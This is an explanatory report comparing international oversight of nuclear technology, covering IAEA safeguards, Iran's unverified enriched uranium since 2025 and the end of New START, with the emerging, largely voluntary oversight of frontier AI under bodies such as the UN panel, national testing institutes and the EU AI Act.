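# Loss of international oversight of nuclear and AI technology as a path to catastrophe

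## What does international oversight of a dual-use technology do?

Nuclear technology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are both dual-use technologies, meaning they can be used for peaceful purposes and for harmful or military ones. Since the 1950s, governments have regulated nuclear technology through treaties, inspections and export rules. They have agreed on much less for AI. Parts of the nuclear system have broken down in recent years, and people who study these risks disagree about whether weak oversight of the two technologies makes a worldwide catastrophe more likely. Almost all experience of what such oversight does, and where it fails, comes from nuclear technology.

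Uranium enrichment is dual-use because the same centrifuges can produce fuel for power reactors or material for bombs. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily in reactors and bombs, from about 0.7% in natural uranium. Most power reactors run on fuel below 5%, while weapon designers want around 90%, which an operator can reach by running the uranium through more centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as material that a state could put into an explosive device without enriching it further (*Safeguards Glossary*, 2022).

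An AI model that finds flaws in software is also dual-use. A browser maker's engineers can run it on their own code and patch the flaws it finds, and an intruder can run it on the same code and break in. The model's output may be identical in both cases. AI is harder to oversee than uranium because inspectors can weigh uranium and lock it behind a seal, whereas anyone who holds a model's files can copy them. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) draws this contrast for autonomous weapons, where building swarms may take the resources of a large actor but the software spreads easily.

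### Five functions, and who performs them

International oversight covers five jobs: setting shared rules, collecting reports, verifying them, enforcing the rules after a breach, and warning other states in a crisis. No nuclear institution does all five.

The central rules come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Its five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other parties agree not to acquire them. In return, every party keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in the mid-1970s, adds guidelines on what its members should sell and on what conditions. These guidelines are not a treaty, and each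 member applies them through its own export licences. Washington and Moscow set limits on their own arsenals through separate bilateral treaties.

The IAEA is responsible for reporting and verification of civilian nuclear material, but it does not count the nuclear-weapon states' warheads. The US-Russian treaties had their own procedures for weapons. Under New START, for instance, the two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bombers and admitted each other's inspectors.

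Enforcement starts with the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states that can find a country in breach and report it to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, as it did on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Its five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and each has a veto, so enforcement against any of them or a close ally is unlikely.

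Governments warn each other of crises through several channels. After the Chernobyl accident, they negotiated a 1986 convention that requires its parties to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. To communicate about military dangers, the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1987 to set up permanently staffed risk reduction centres, and promised in 1988 to give each other advance notice of long-range missile launches.

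These functions can fail separately. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran to the IAEA's Board, the Director General recounts replying that the safeguards agreement allowed no suspension under any circumstances. Most of the verification stopped even though the rule stayed in force.

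### How safeguards work

The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through a system of declarations, accounting, monitoring and inspection called safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

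The process begins when an NPT party without nuclear weapons concludes a mandatory agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and then declares what material it has and where. The state must also provide design information for each facility: the layout, the quantities and forms of material, the routes material takes through the plant, and the operator's accounting procedures. The older version of this rule let a state wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current version requires a first notice as soon as the state decides to build, which gives inspectors time to plan their measurement points and check the building against the drawings during construction.

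The IAEA then needs to know how much missing material matters and how quickly it must detect the loss. It measures the amount in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Because the uranium figure counts only uranium-235, about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% makes up one significant quantity. These figures allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction.

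The IAEA's timeliness goals set how quickly a diversion of nuclear material should be detected. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the goal was one month for unirradiated direct-use material, which means plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a state could turn into weapon parts without first separating it from radioactive spent fuel. The goal was three months for such material inside irradiated fuel and a year for material that would first need further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. These goals applied to states where the Agency had not yet concluded that nothing was undeclared. They only roughly match the time a prepared state would need to make metal bomb components, which the Agency puts at one to three weeks from highly enriched uranium compounds and seven to ten days from metal. A state that diverted metal the day after an inspection could finish the components before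 the next monthly visit, although it would still have to assemble the device. The chapter on safeguards concepts in the 2022 edition no longer lists the goals and treats detection time as something to plan state by state.

Accounting comes next. The operator divides the plant into areas and keeps a balance for each one, much as a shop does with stock:

*material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory*

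In a plant that handles gas, powder or liquid, the result is rarely zero, because every measurement carries some error. The IAEA therefore tests whether the discrepancy is larger than measurement error can explain. A thief could try to stay within that margin, and the IAEA concedes that the test is unlikely to catch this where measurements are poor or the throughput is very large. The other way to cheat is to take material and leave the books unchanged, which an inspector can discover only by measuring the containers.

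The IAEA calculates *n*, the number of containers an inspector must measure, with the formula *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the total number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing a theft, and *D* is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty to get the amount in question. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in each, so that a thief would have to empty ten to get a significant quantity. The inspector must check 21 containers to have a 90% chance of picking at least one empty one, but only three for a 20% chance. The IAEA used these two percentages as its "high" and "low" detection levels in 2001.

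Inspectors cannot always be at every site, so between visits they rely on seals and cameras. An electronic seal logs each opening and closing of the loop that holds a container shut, and a camera records movement in the room. Together they maintain what the Agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken, verified record of where nuclear material is and what condition it is in. As long as the record remains so, inspectors do not have to remeasure a drum they measured last year. Confidence in the record depends on the time since the measurement, surveillance in the meantime and proof that the data are authentic, according to *Attaining and maintaining a continuity of knowledge* (2014), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A broken seal does not prove theft, but it requires inspectors to measure the material again, which they can do only if the state lets them in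 and they can still reach the material.

During inspections, the Agency's staff compare the state's records with its nuclear material, check seals, review camera footage and take samples. They also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloth. Laboratories then examine single particles from the cloth, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across, for signs of nuclear work that the state did not declare.

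Most of this oversight checks whether a state's declaration is correct. Checking whether it is complete is harder, as the IAEA learned in the early 1990s when undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states with full safeguards agreements. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model text that gives inspectors more information and access to more places in states that accept it. The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, only if the state has both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. Without the protocol, it can conclude at most that the declared material remains in peaceful activities.

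If the Agency cannot reach even that conclusion, the matter goes to the Board. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and sites. It also found that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", a finding that Iran's safeguards agreement provides for. The Board can therefore act without proof of a bomb programme if the Agency cannot rule out diversion. The Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, its first referral of the country in 20 years, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

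### Lost, absent and divided oversight

People who complain of weak oversight may mean that it has been lost, that it never existed, or that too many bodies share it. In arguments about catastrophe, people often switch between these meanings, though the evidence for each is different.

International oversight can be lost only where it once worked. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors still had no access to those sites. But the Agency still has its earlier measurements, the design information and years of operating records. If inspectors return, they can compare what they find with these records, though the records become less useful over time.

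There is no such baseline where oversight never existed. After eight years of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, Trager writes, governments barely managed to agree in December 2021 on ten more days of discussion. No treaty obliges states to open work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, to international inspectors either, and governments have not agreed on a unit to count, as they did for nuclear material with the significant quantity. Oversight can still be established later. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed, but the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties followed.

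Fragmented governance means rules and institutions split among many bodies or states, with gaps, overlaps or conflicts between them. Overlap alone does little obvious harm. EU countries accept inspections from both the European body EURATOM and the IAEA, and Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency, as Hiroshima for Peace notes. Gaps are more worrying. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities or items. Even a state under full safeguards may withdraw material from them for a permitted military use, such as submarine reactors, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. The danger therefore depends less on the number of institutions than on which material, actors or warnings none of them covers.

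### From a gap to a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A single nuclear bomb could kill hundreds of thousands of people in one city, but it would be neither kind of catastrophe unless it set off something larger. A large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, and it would also be an existential one if the survivors could not rebuild. Showing that oversight prevents such a war therefore does not by itself show that it prevents extinction.

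The claim tested here is that a gap in oversight changes what some actors do or know, that this makes a harmful event more likely, and that the event grows into a catastrophe. For one kind of event, the probability of catastrophe by that route is the probability of the event times the probability that it escalates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gap raises the yearly chance of a diverted bomb exploding from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that one such explosion in fifty leads to a global catastrophe. The gap then adds 0.002 percentage points to the yearly probability of catastrophe. A missing hotline would instead raise the probability of escalation, since it makes escalation harder to stop but leaves the first explosion as likely as before.

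Oversight affects what governments know about each other, which matters even if nobody cheats. A government that can no longer see a rival's uranium may assume the worst and attack. Calling weak oversight a "risk factor", a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe without being one itself, assumes that it leads to danger through some version of this chain. Danger can also cause the loss of oversight. In Iran, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the bombing because they were not safe. When a gap in oversight appears alongside danger, it may be a cause, a result or both, and finding out which requires checking each link in the chain.

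## How much nuclear oversight has been lost?

The largest recent loss is in Iran, where the IAEA has been unable to check about nine tonnes of enriched uranium since June 2025. The United States and Russia have also stopped inspecting each other's nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting those weapons expired in February 2026. Most of the safeguards system outside Iran still works.

### Iran up to the war of 2026

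Iran began to cut back inspections four years before the bombing. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, it had limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped telling the IAEA about new facilities at the planning stage. It also shut inspectors out of the workshops that make its centrifuges, so the Agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has. Director General Rafael Grossi's report to the IAEA Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026), describes these restrictions. Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

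On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran told the Agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but cancelled when Israel attacked. Israel bombed several nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. Inspectors have still never seen the Isfahan plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. In February 2026 the Agency offered to examine the plant's design in Tehran instead of on site, but in November it was still waiting for access and said it was "increasingly concerned" (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

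Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The IAEA assessed that the June strikes affected eight of them, seven of which held nuclear material, and did not affect 13. The remaining one is the new plant at Isfahan, which Iran later said had also been attacked.

Inspections gradually resumed at the 13 undamaged facilities. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August 2025. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The Agency carried out ten inspections in October and November, three at Bushehr and seven at four facilities in Tehran. On 20 November, the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Iran had taken no steps to implement it by then, according to the Arms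 Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Iran nevertheless kept letting inspectors into undamaged sites, though not into any of the bombed facilities. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged site at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. The IAEA's list of visits contradicts the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), which describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025.

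### Did the 2026 war reach nuclear sites?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after Grossi attended a round of US-Iranian negotiations in Geneva. Reports conflict on whether the attacks hit nuclear sites. The Associated Press lists only military targets: command facilities, air defences, launch sites and airfields. Grossi told the Board on 2 March that there was no indication so far that any nuclear installation had been damaged or hit (IAEA (2026)).

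That statement was out of date within a day. On 3 March the Agency saw in commercial satellite images that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. Iran later reported further attacks on the Natanz site, and four on the site of the Bushehr power plant between early March and late April. Images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, which the Agency does not class as a nuclear facility. The IAEA said in its 4 June report that the attacks had included "the sites of some nuclear facilities". So the answer is yes, though satellite images cannot show what happened to the uranium underground.

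The new war also undid most of the recovery in inspections. In February the Agency could still confirm that two facilities in Tehran had not been reprocessing (chemically separating plutonium or uranium from irradiated material) as of late December 2025. By June it could no longer confirm this. It had stopped all fieldwork in Iran when the attacks began, and in his June statement to the Board, Grossi mentioned only one visit since, to Bushehr at the start of that month.

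On 17 June Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that envisaged a final deal on the enriched uranium, which might be diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision. A week later Grossi expected inspections to go ahead and was working out the details, Reuters reported in *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Iran then kept inspectors out of a research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran despite repeated notices of planned visits, according to the Persian text of the IAEA's November report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

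### From the referral to the November Board meeting

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 for a resolution by the United States, Britain, France and Germany to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against it, eight states abstained, and one did not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to diplomats cited in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

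The referral has not reopened any facility to inspectors. China and Russia can veto any new sanctions, and both condemned the resolution on the day of the vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council's earlier sanctions, which the 2015 deal had suspended, had already returned in September 2025, though Iran does not recognise their return. Pezeshkian said after the vote that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

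In his next report, on 13 November, Grossi wrote that the Agency had received no information on the state of Iran's declared facilities, apart from Bushehr. The Agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as Hürriyet Daily News quoted the report. Grossi suggested smaller, gradual technical steps that might let inspectors return before a wider agreement. In October he had told the Security Council that the two sides could revisit the Cairo agreement.

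The Board discussed the report the following week. The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported. Days earlier, deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi had said Iran would keep inspectors out of the damaged facilities until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

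### How much uranium, and for how long?

The last estimate of Iran's uranium stock is for 13 June 2025, the day the first strikes began. Most of it was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that operators feed into centrifuges as a gas. The first two columns below come from the IAEA. The third is the mass multiplied by the highest enrichment in each group, which gives an upper limit on the uranium-235 content.

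| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

The last row is the most concerning. At 25 kg of uranium-235 each, 265 kg is about 10.6 significant quantities. Grossi gave a similar figure when he warned that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, the Associated Press reported. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the Agency estimated the rest from what Iran had told it and the plants' past operating records. Without the unverified 8 kg, the total would still be about 10.4 significant quantities.

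The uranium in the second row contains more uranium-235 than the uranium in the last row, but it needs much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon. Most enrichment work comes at the start, when an operator must remove a great deal of uranium-238 to raise the concentration of uranium-235 slightly. By the time uranium reaches 60%, the operator has done about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%.

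Someone would still need working centrifuges for the last 1%. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its bombed facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. This is reassuring about the known plants, but it is little evidence about the new one at Isfahan or any centrifuges that Iran may have made since 2021 and stored elsewhere.

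The delay is also far longer than safeguards allow for. In late July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to check highly enriched uranium every month and said that a check was already overdue. By early December 2026, nearly 18 months had passed since the last one. The monthly checks were supposed to give other governments some warning. Inspectors who returned now might discover that uranium was missing, but possibly long after someone had taken it.

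None of this shows that Iran has diverted uranium. "Unverified" means that the IAEA cannot confirm where the material is, and it could still be where Iran left it. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Before the 2026 war, the Agency had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The vehicles could have been moving uranium, but they could equally have been there for repairs or protection against another attack.

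Even with access, inspectors could not immediately settle the question. Suppose they returned and found 400 kg of the 60% uranium. The missing 41 kg would be almost one significant quantity, and they would have to work out whether it had leaked from damaged containers, lay under rubble or had gone to a secret site. At a bombed plant, they would depend much more on Iran's account of what happened than at an intact one, where they would have seals, camera footage and recent measurements. Iran has not yet given that account.

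### Who is responsible for the gap?

Iran blames the attacks for the loss of normal inspections. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). In a letter of 3 November, Iran argued that normal inspections could not resume while Trump was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again. Najafi had told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible".

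Iran also fears that information from inspections will guide new strikes. Its concern grew when the US State Department offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work. Iran said the offer could draw inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering", and Grossi replied that the Agency would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times. Both rounds of strikes came a day after IAEA action on Iran, the first after the Board's finding of 12 June 2025 and the second after Grossi's report of 27 February 2026. This timing does not prove that inspectors' data helped anyone choose a target, and both attackers have their own intelligence services. But the Board's resolution of November 2025 asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's uranium. The United States sits on the Board, so an accurate report would tell one of the governments that bombed Iran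 where the uranium is.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany blame Iran. They told the Board in November that, according to Grossi, "no current technical reason" prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return. The Agency takes a similar view of the law. It acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns. But when Iran wrote in February that removing the threats would create the conditions for cooperation, Grossi answered that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on their removal.

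Both accounts explain part of what happened. The attacks stopped the inspections in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Iran's decisions explain much of what followed, since it admitted inspectors to undamaged facilities within months of the first strikes but never to the damaged ones. Danger from rubble or new attacks cannot fully explain this, because Iran has also withheld the written report on its uranium that its safeguards agreement requires, which it could submit without letting inspectors into the damaged sites. Fear of targeting better explains that refusal. Neither account explains the restrictions Iran imposed in 2021, before the strikes but after the United States had abandoned the 2015 deal.

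### New START

New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range nuclear weapons, and it counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more.

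Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its front section so the inspectors could count the warheads and compare the number with the one declared for that missile. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when they moved, converted or destroyed treaty-limited weapons. By early 2023 they had completed 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

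This system broke down well before the treaty ended. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine and coming under Western sanctions, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own over the next few months. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

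In their last full exchange of data, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. Estimates became less certain afterwards. The US State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the limit for most of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The United States could count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile.

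Inspections under New START had already stopped when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry removed the legal limit on deployed weapons and the promise not to interfere with the satellites and other means that each side used to monitor compliance. It also removed the procedures under which inspections could have restarted without a new treaty. The two presidents could not extend the treaty again because it allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021. Both countries keep warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles, so either could exceed the old limit without building new warheads or missiles.

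The two countries had gone without inspections before. START I expired in December 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect, but negotiators had nearly finished the new treaty when the old one expired. They had no comparable draft in February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. A mutual promise could keep both arsenals within those limits, but without inspections neither side could confirm that the other was keeping it.

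Trump has repeatedly called for nuclear talks that include both China and Russia. As the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18 and 19 November opened in Shenzhen, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that he had said he would discuss nuclear disarmament during his visit. Even productive talks there would have left most of an agreement still to be negotiated. China has never accepted limits on its arsenal or foreign inspections of its warheads, and it has long argued that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first because their stockpiles are several times larger. New START took about a year to negotiate, even though the United States and Russia had decades of experience inspecting each other.

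### The NPT Review Conference and French secrecy

The parties to the NPT normally meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. They adopt a final document by consensus, so a single government can block it. The conference that ended in May 2026 failed to reach consensus, as did those in 2015 and 2022. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces had seized. The 2026 conference met while the United States, one of the treaty's original sponsors, was at war with Iran, another party.

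A failed conference leaves the parties' legal obligations in place, because they extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995 and safeguards agreements do not depend on a final document. But the conferences are where states without nuclear weapons press the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm and to reveal more about their arsenals. At the last successful one, in 2010, the parties encouraged the five to agree on a standard form for reporting such information. After three failures in a row, the parties have gone 16 years without agreeing on any further steps.

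Some of the five are now revealing less. France has decided to stop publishing the size of its nuclear arsenal. Its presidents had given a figure since 2008, when Nicolas Sarkozy said the total would fall below 300 warheads, and in 2020 Emmanuel Macron said it was under 300. Britain stopped publishing the number of its operational warheads in 2021, though it still announced an upper limit for its total stockpile.

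France's decision to stop publishing its warhead total is a smaller loss than the end of New START inspections. No foreign inspector ever counted France's warheads, and no treaty required it to publish the total, so other governments have lost a voluntary statement that they could not check. Outside analysts can still estimate the total from the number of French submarines, missiles and aircraft, but they will have more trouble noticing changes, because France could add warheads without building another submarine.

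### What still works

Nearly every country belongs to the NPT. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but no other country has left. Iran remains a party. In the letter ruling out normal inspections for now, it also reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press. This may be only diplomatic language, but a formal withdrawal would end Iran's duty under the treaty to accept inspections of its nuclear material. As long as Iran remains a party, it can readmit inspectors without negotiating a new legal basis for their work.

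Routine safeguards also continue in most of the world. Inspectors can still measure fuel in Japan and check seals in Brazil. Their loss of access to Iran's enrichment plants is serious because Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT to have produced uranium enriched up to 60%.

Even in Iran, inspections continue at Bushehr. The Agency visited the plant in September and October 2026, checked its inventory of nuclear material and examined design information for its reactors. It also began preparing to verify spent fuel before Iran moves it to a new dry storage facility, probably in 2027. Bushehr is easier to inspect than the bombed sites. Its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and Iran has less reason to hide a power station than its most valuable uranium. The visits cannot show where the uranium enriched to 60% is, but they keep inspectors working in Iran and maintain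 a verified record of at least one nuclear site there.

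## What international oversight of advanced AI exists?

No worldwide body has ever had a binding right to inspect frontier AI models. AI therefore has had no loss of oversight like those in Iran and under New START. The European Union gained a binding right to inspect models in August 2026, but only those on its own market. Since 2022, governments have set up scientific panels, testing institutes, regional laws and export rules, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and they cover different companies and risks.

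Of the five functions of oversight, governments have made the most progress on shared rules, at least on paper. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties promise to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in their use of AI. The convention excludes national defence and provides for no inspectors, and each party reports on its own compliance. There is no worldwide agency for AI companies to report to, so they report to regulators in places such as Brussels and California. Outsiders can usually verify a company's claims about a model only with the company's permission, though EU officials now have the power to demand access. Enforcement is up to individual governments or the EU. Crisis warning relies on the US-Chinese channel, which neither government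 has publicly shown to be working.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What outsiders can inspect | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nobody | Models that companies agree to share | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Documents and the models themselves | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
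| US chip export controls | Sellers and resellers of controlled chips | Shipments and buyers | Fines, prison or a trade ban |
| White House accord | Six US companies, without legal force | Whatever an outside auditor examines | No legal penalty |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments, politically | Nothing | No published consequence |

### Panels and testing institutes

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on non-military AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others can discuss that evidence. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can review research on whether models help people build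 weapons, but it cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and governments can ignore its reports without breaking any rule.

The International AI Safety Report serves a similar purpose outside the UN. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Having two such bodies does little harm, but both depend on published research and what companies choose to disclose, whereas IAEA inspectors take their own measurements.

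National AI institutes come closer to verification because their staff test models themselves. Britain announced the first in 2023, with £100 million in funding over two years, according to the think tank Chatham House. The United States then promoted an international network of institutes that test frontier models together, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included Japan, Kenya, the EU and Australia, but not China.

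These institutes mostly get access to models through voluntary agreements, and Chatham House points out that regulators generally cannot compel companies to disclose training data or safety results. A company that disliked an institute's findings could decline to share its next model. Shutting out a foreign institute would usually break no legal obligation, unlike Iran's decision to shut out the IAEA.

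Testing an AI model also gives less certain results than measuring uranium. An inspector can weigh a drum of uranium to within a known margin of error. But when a tester cannot get a model to break into a network, someone with better prompts or extra software may still succeed a month later. So even with full access, an AI inspectorate could not yet offer a conclusion as firm as the IAEA's finding that declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

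### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has the strongest inspection powers over AI of any international body. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The main rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Companies must keep technical documentation on every such model. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model, with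 access to the source code if necessary. It can also bring in independent experts.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order covers only the EU market. A developer could keep running the same model elsewhere, so the order's effect depends on how much the developer wants European customers.

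The EU AI Act has two exemptions that matter for catastrophic risk. It does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although a company may use its most capable system internally, with internet access, for months before selling it.

Chatham House analysts argue that the EU has moved towards softer rules under pressure from industry and out of concern about an American backlash. They call its code of practice for general-purpose models "highly contested" and non-binding, but companies that refuse to sign the code must still obey the AI Act. A better reason to doubt the EU's approach is that by early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. Chatham House puts the funding for implementing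 and enforcing the Act at €1 billion, far less than the largest developers spend on computing alone.

### Chip controls and the White House accord

The US government controls access to AI through hardware. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, including many made abroad with American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

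Renting had been a large gap in controls on chip sales. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Smuggling is hard to measure, but if these estimates are roughly right, controls on sales alone would have missed well over a third of the supply.

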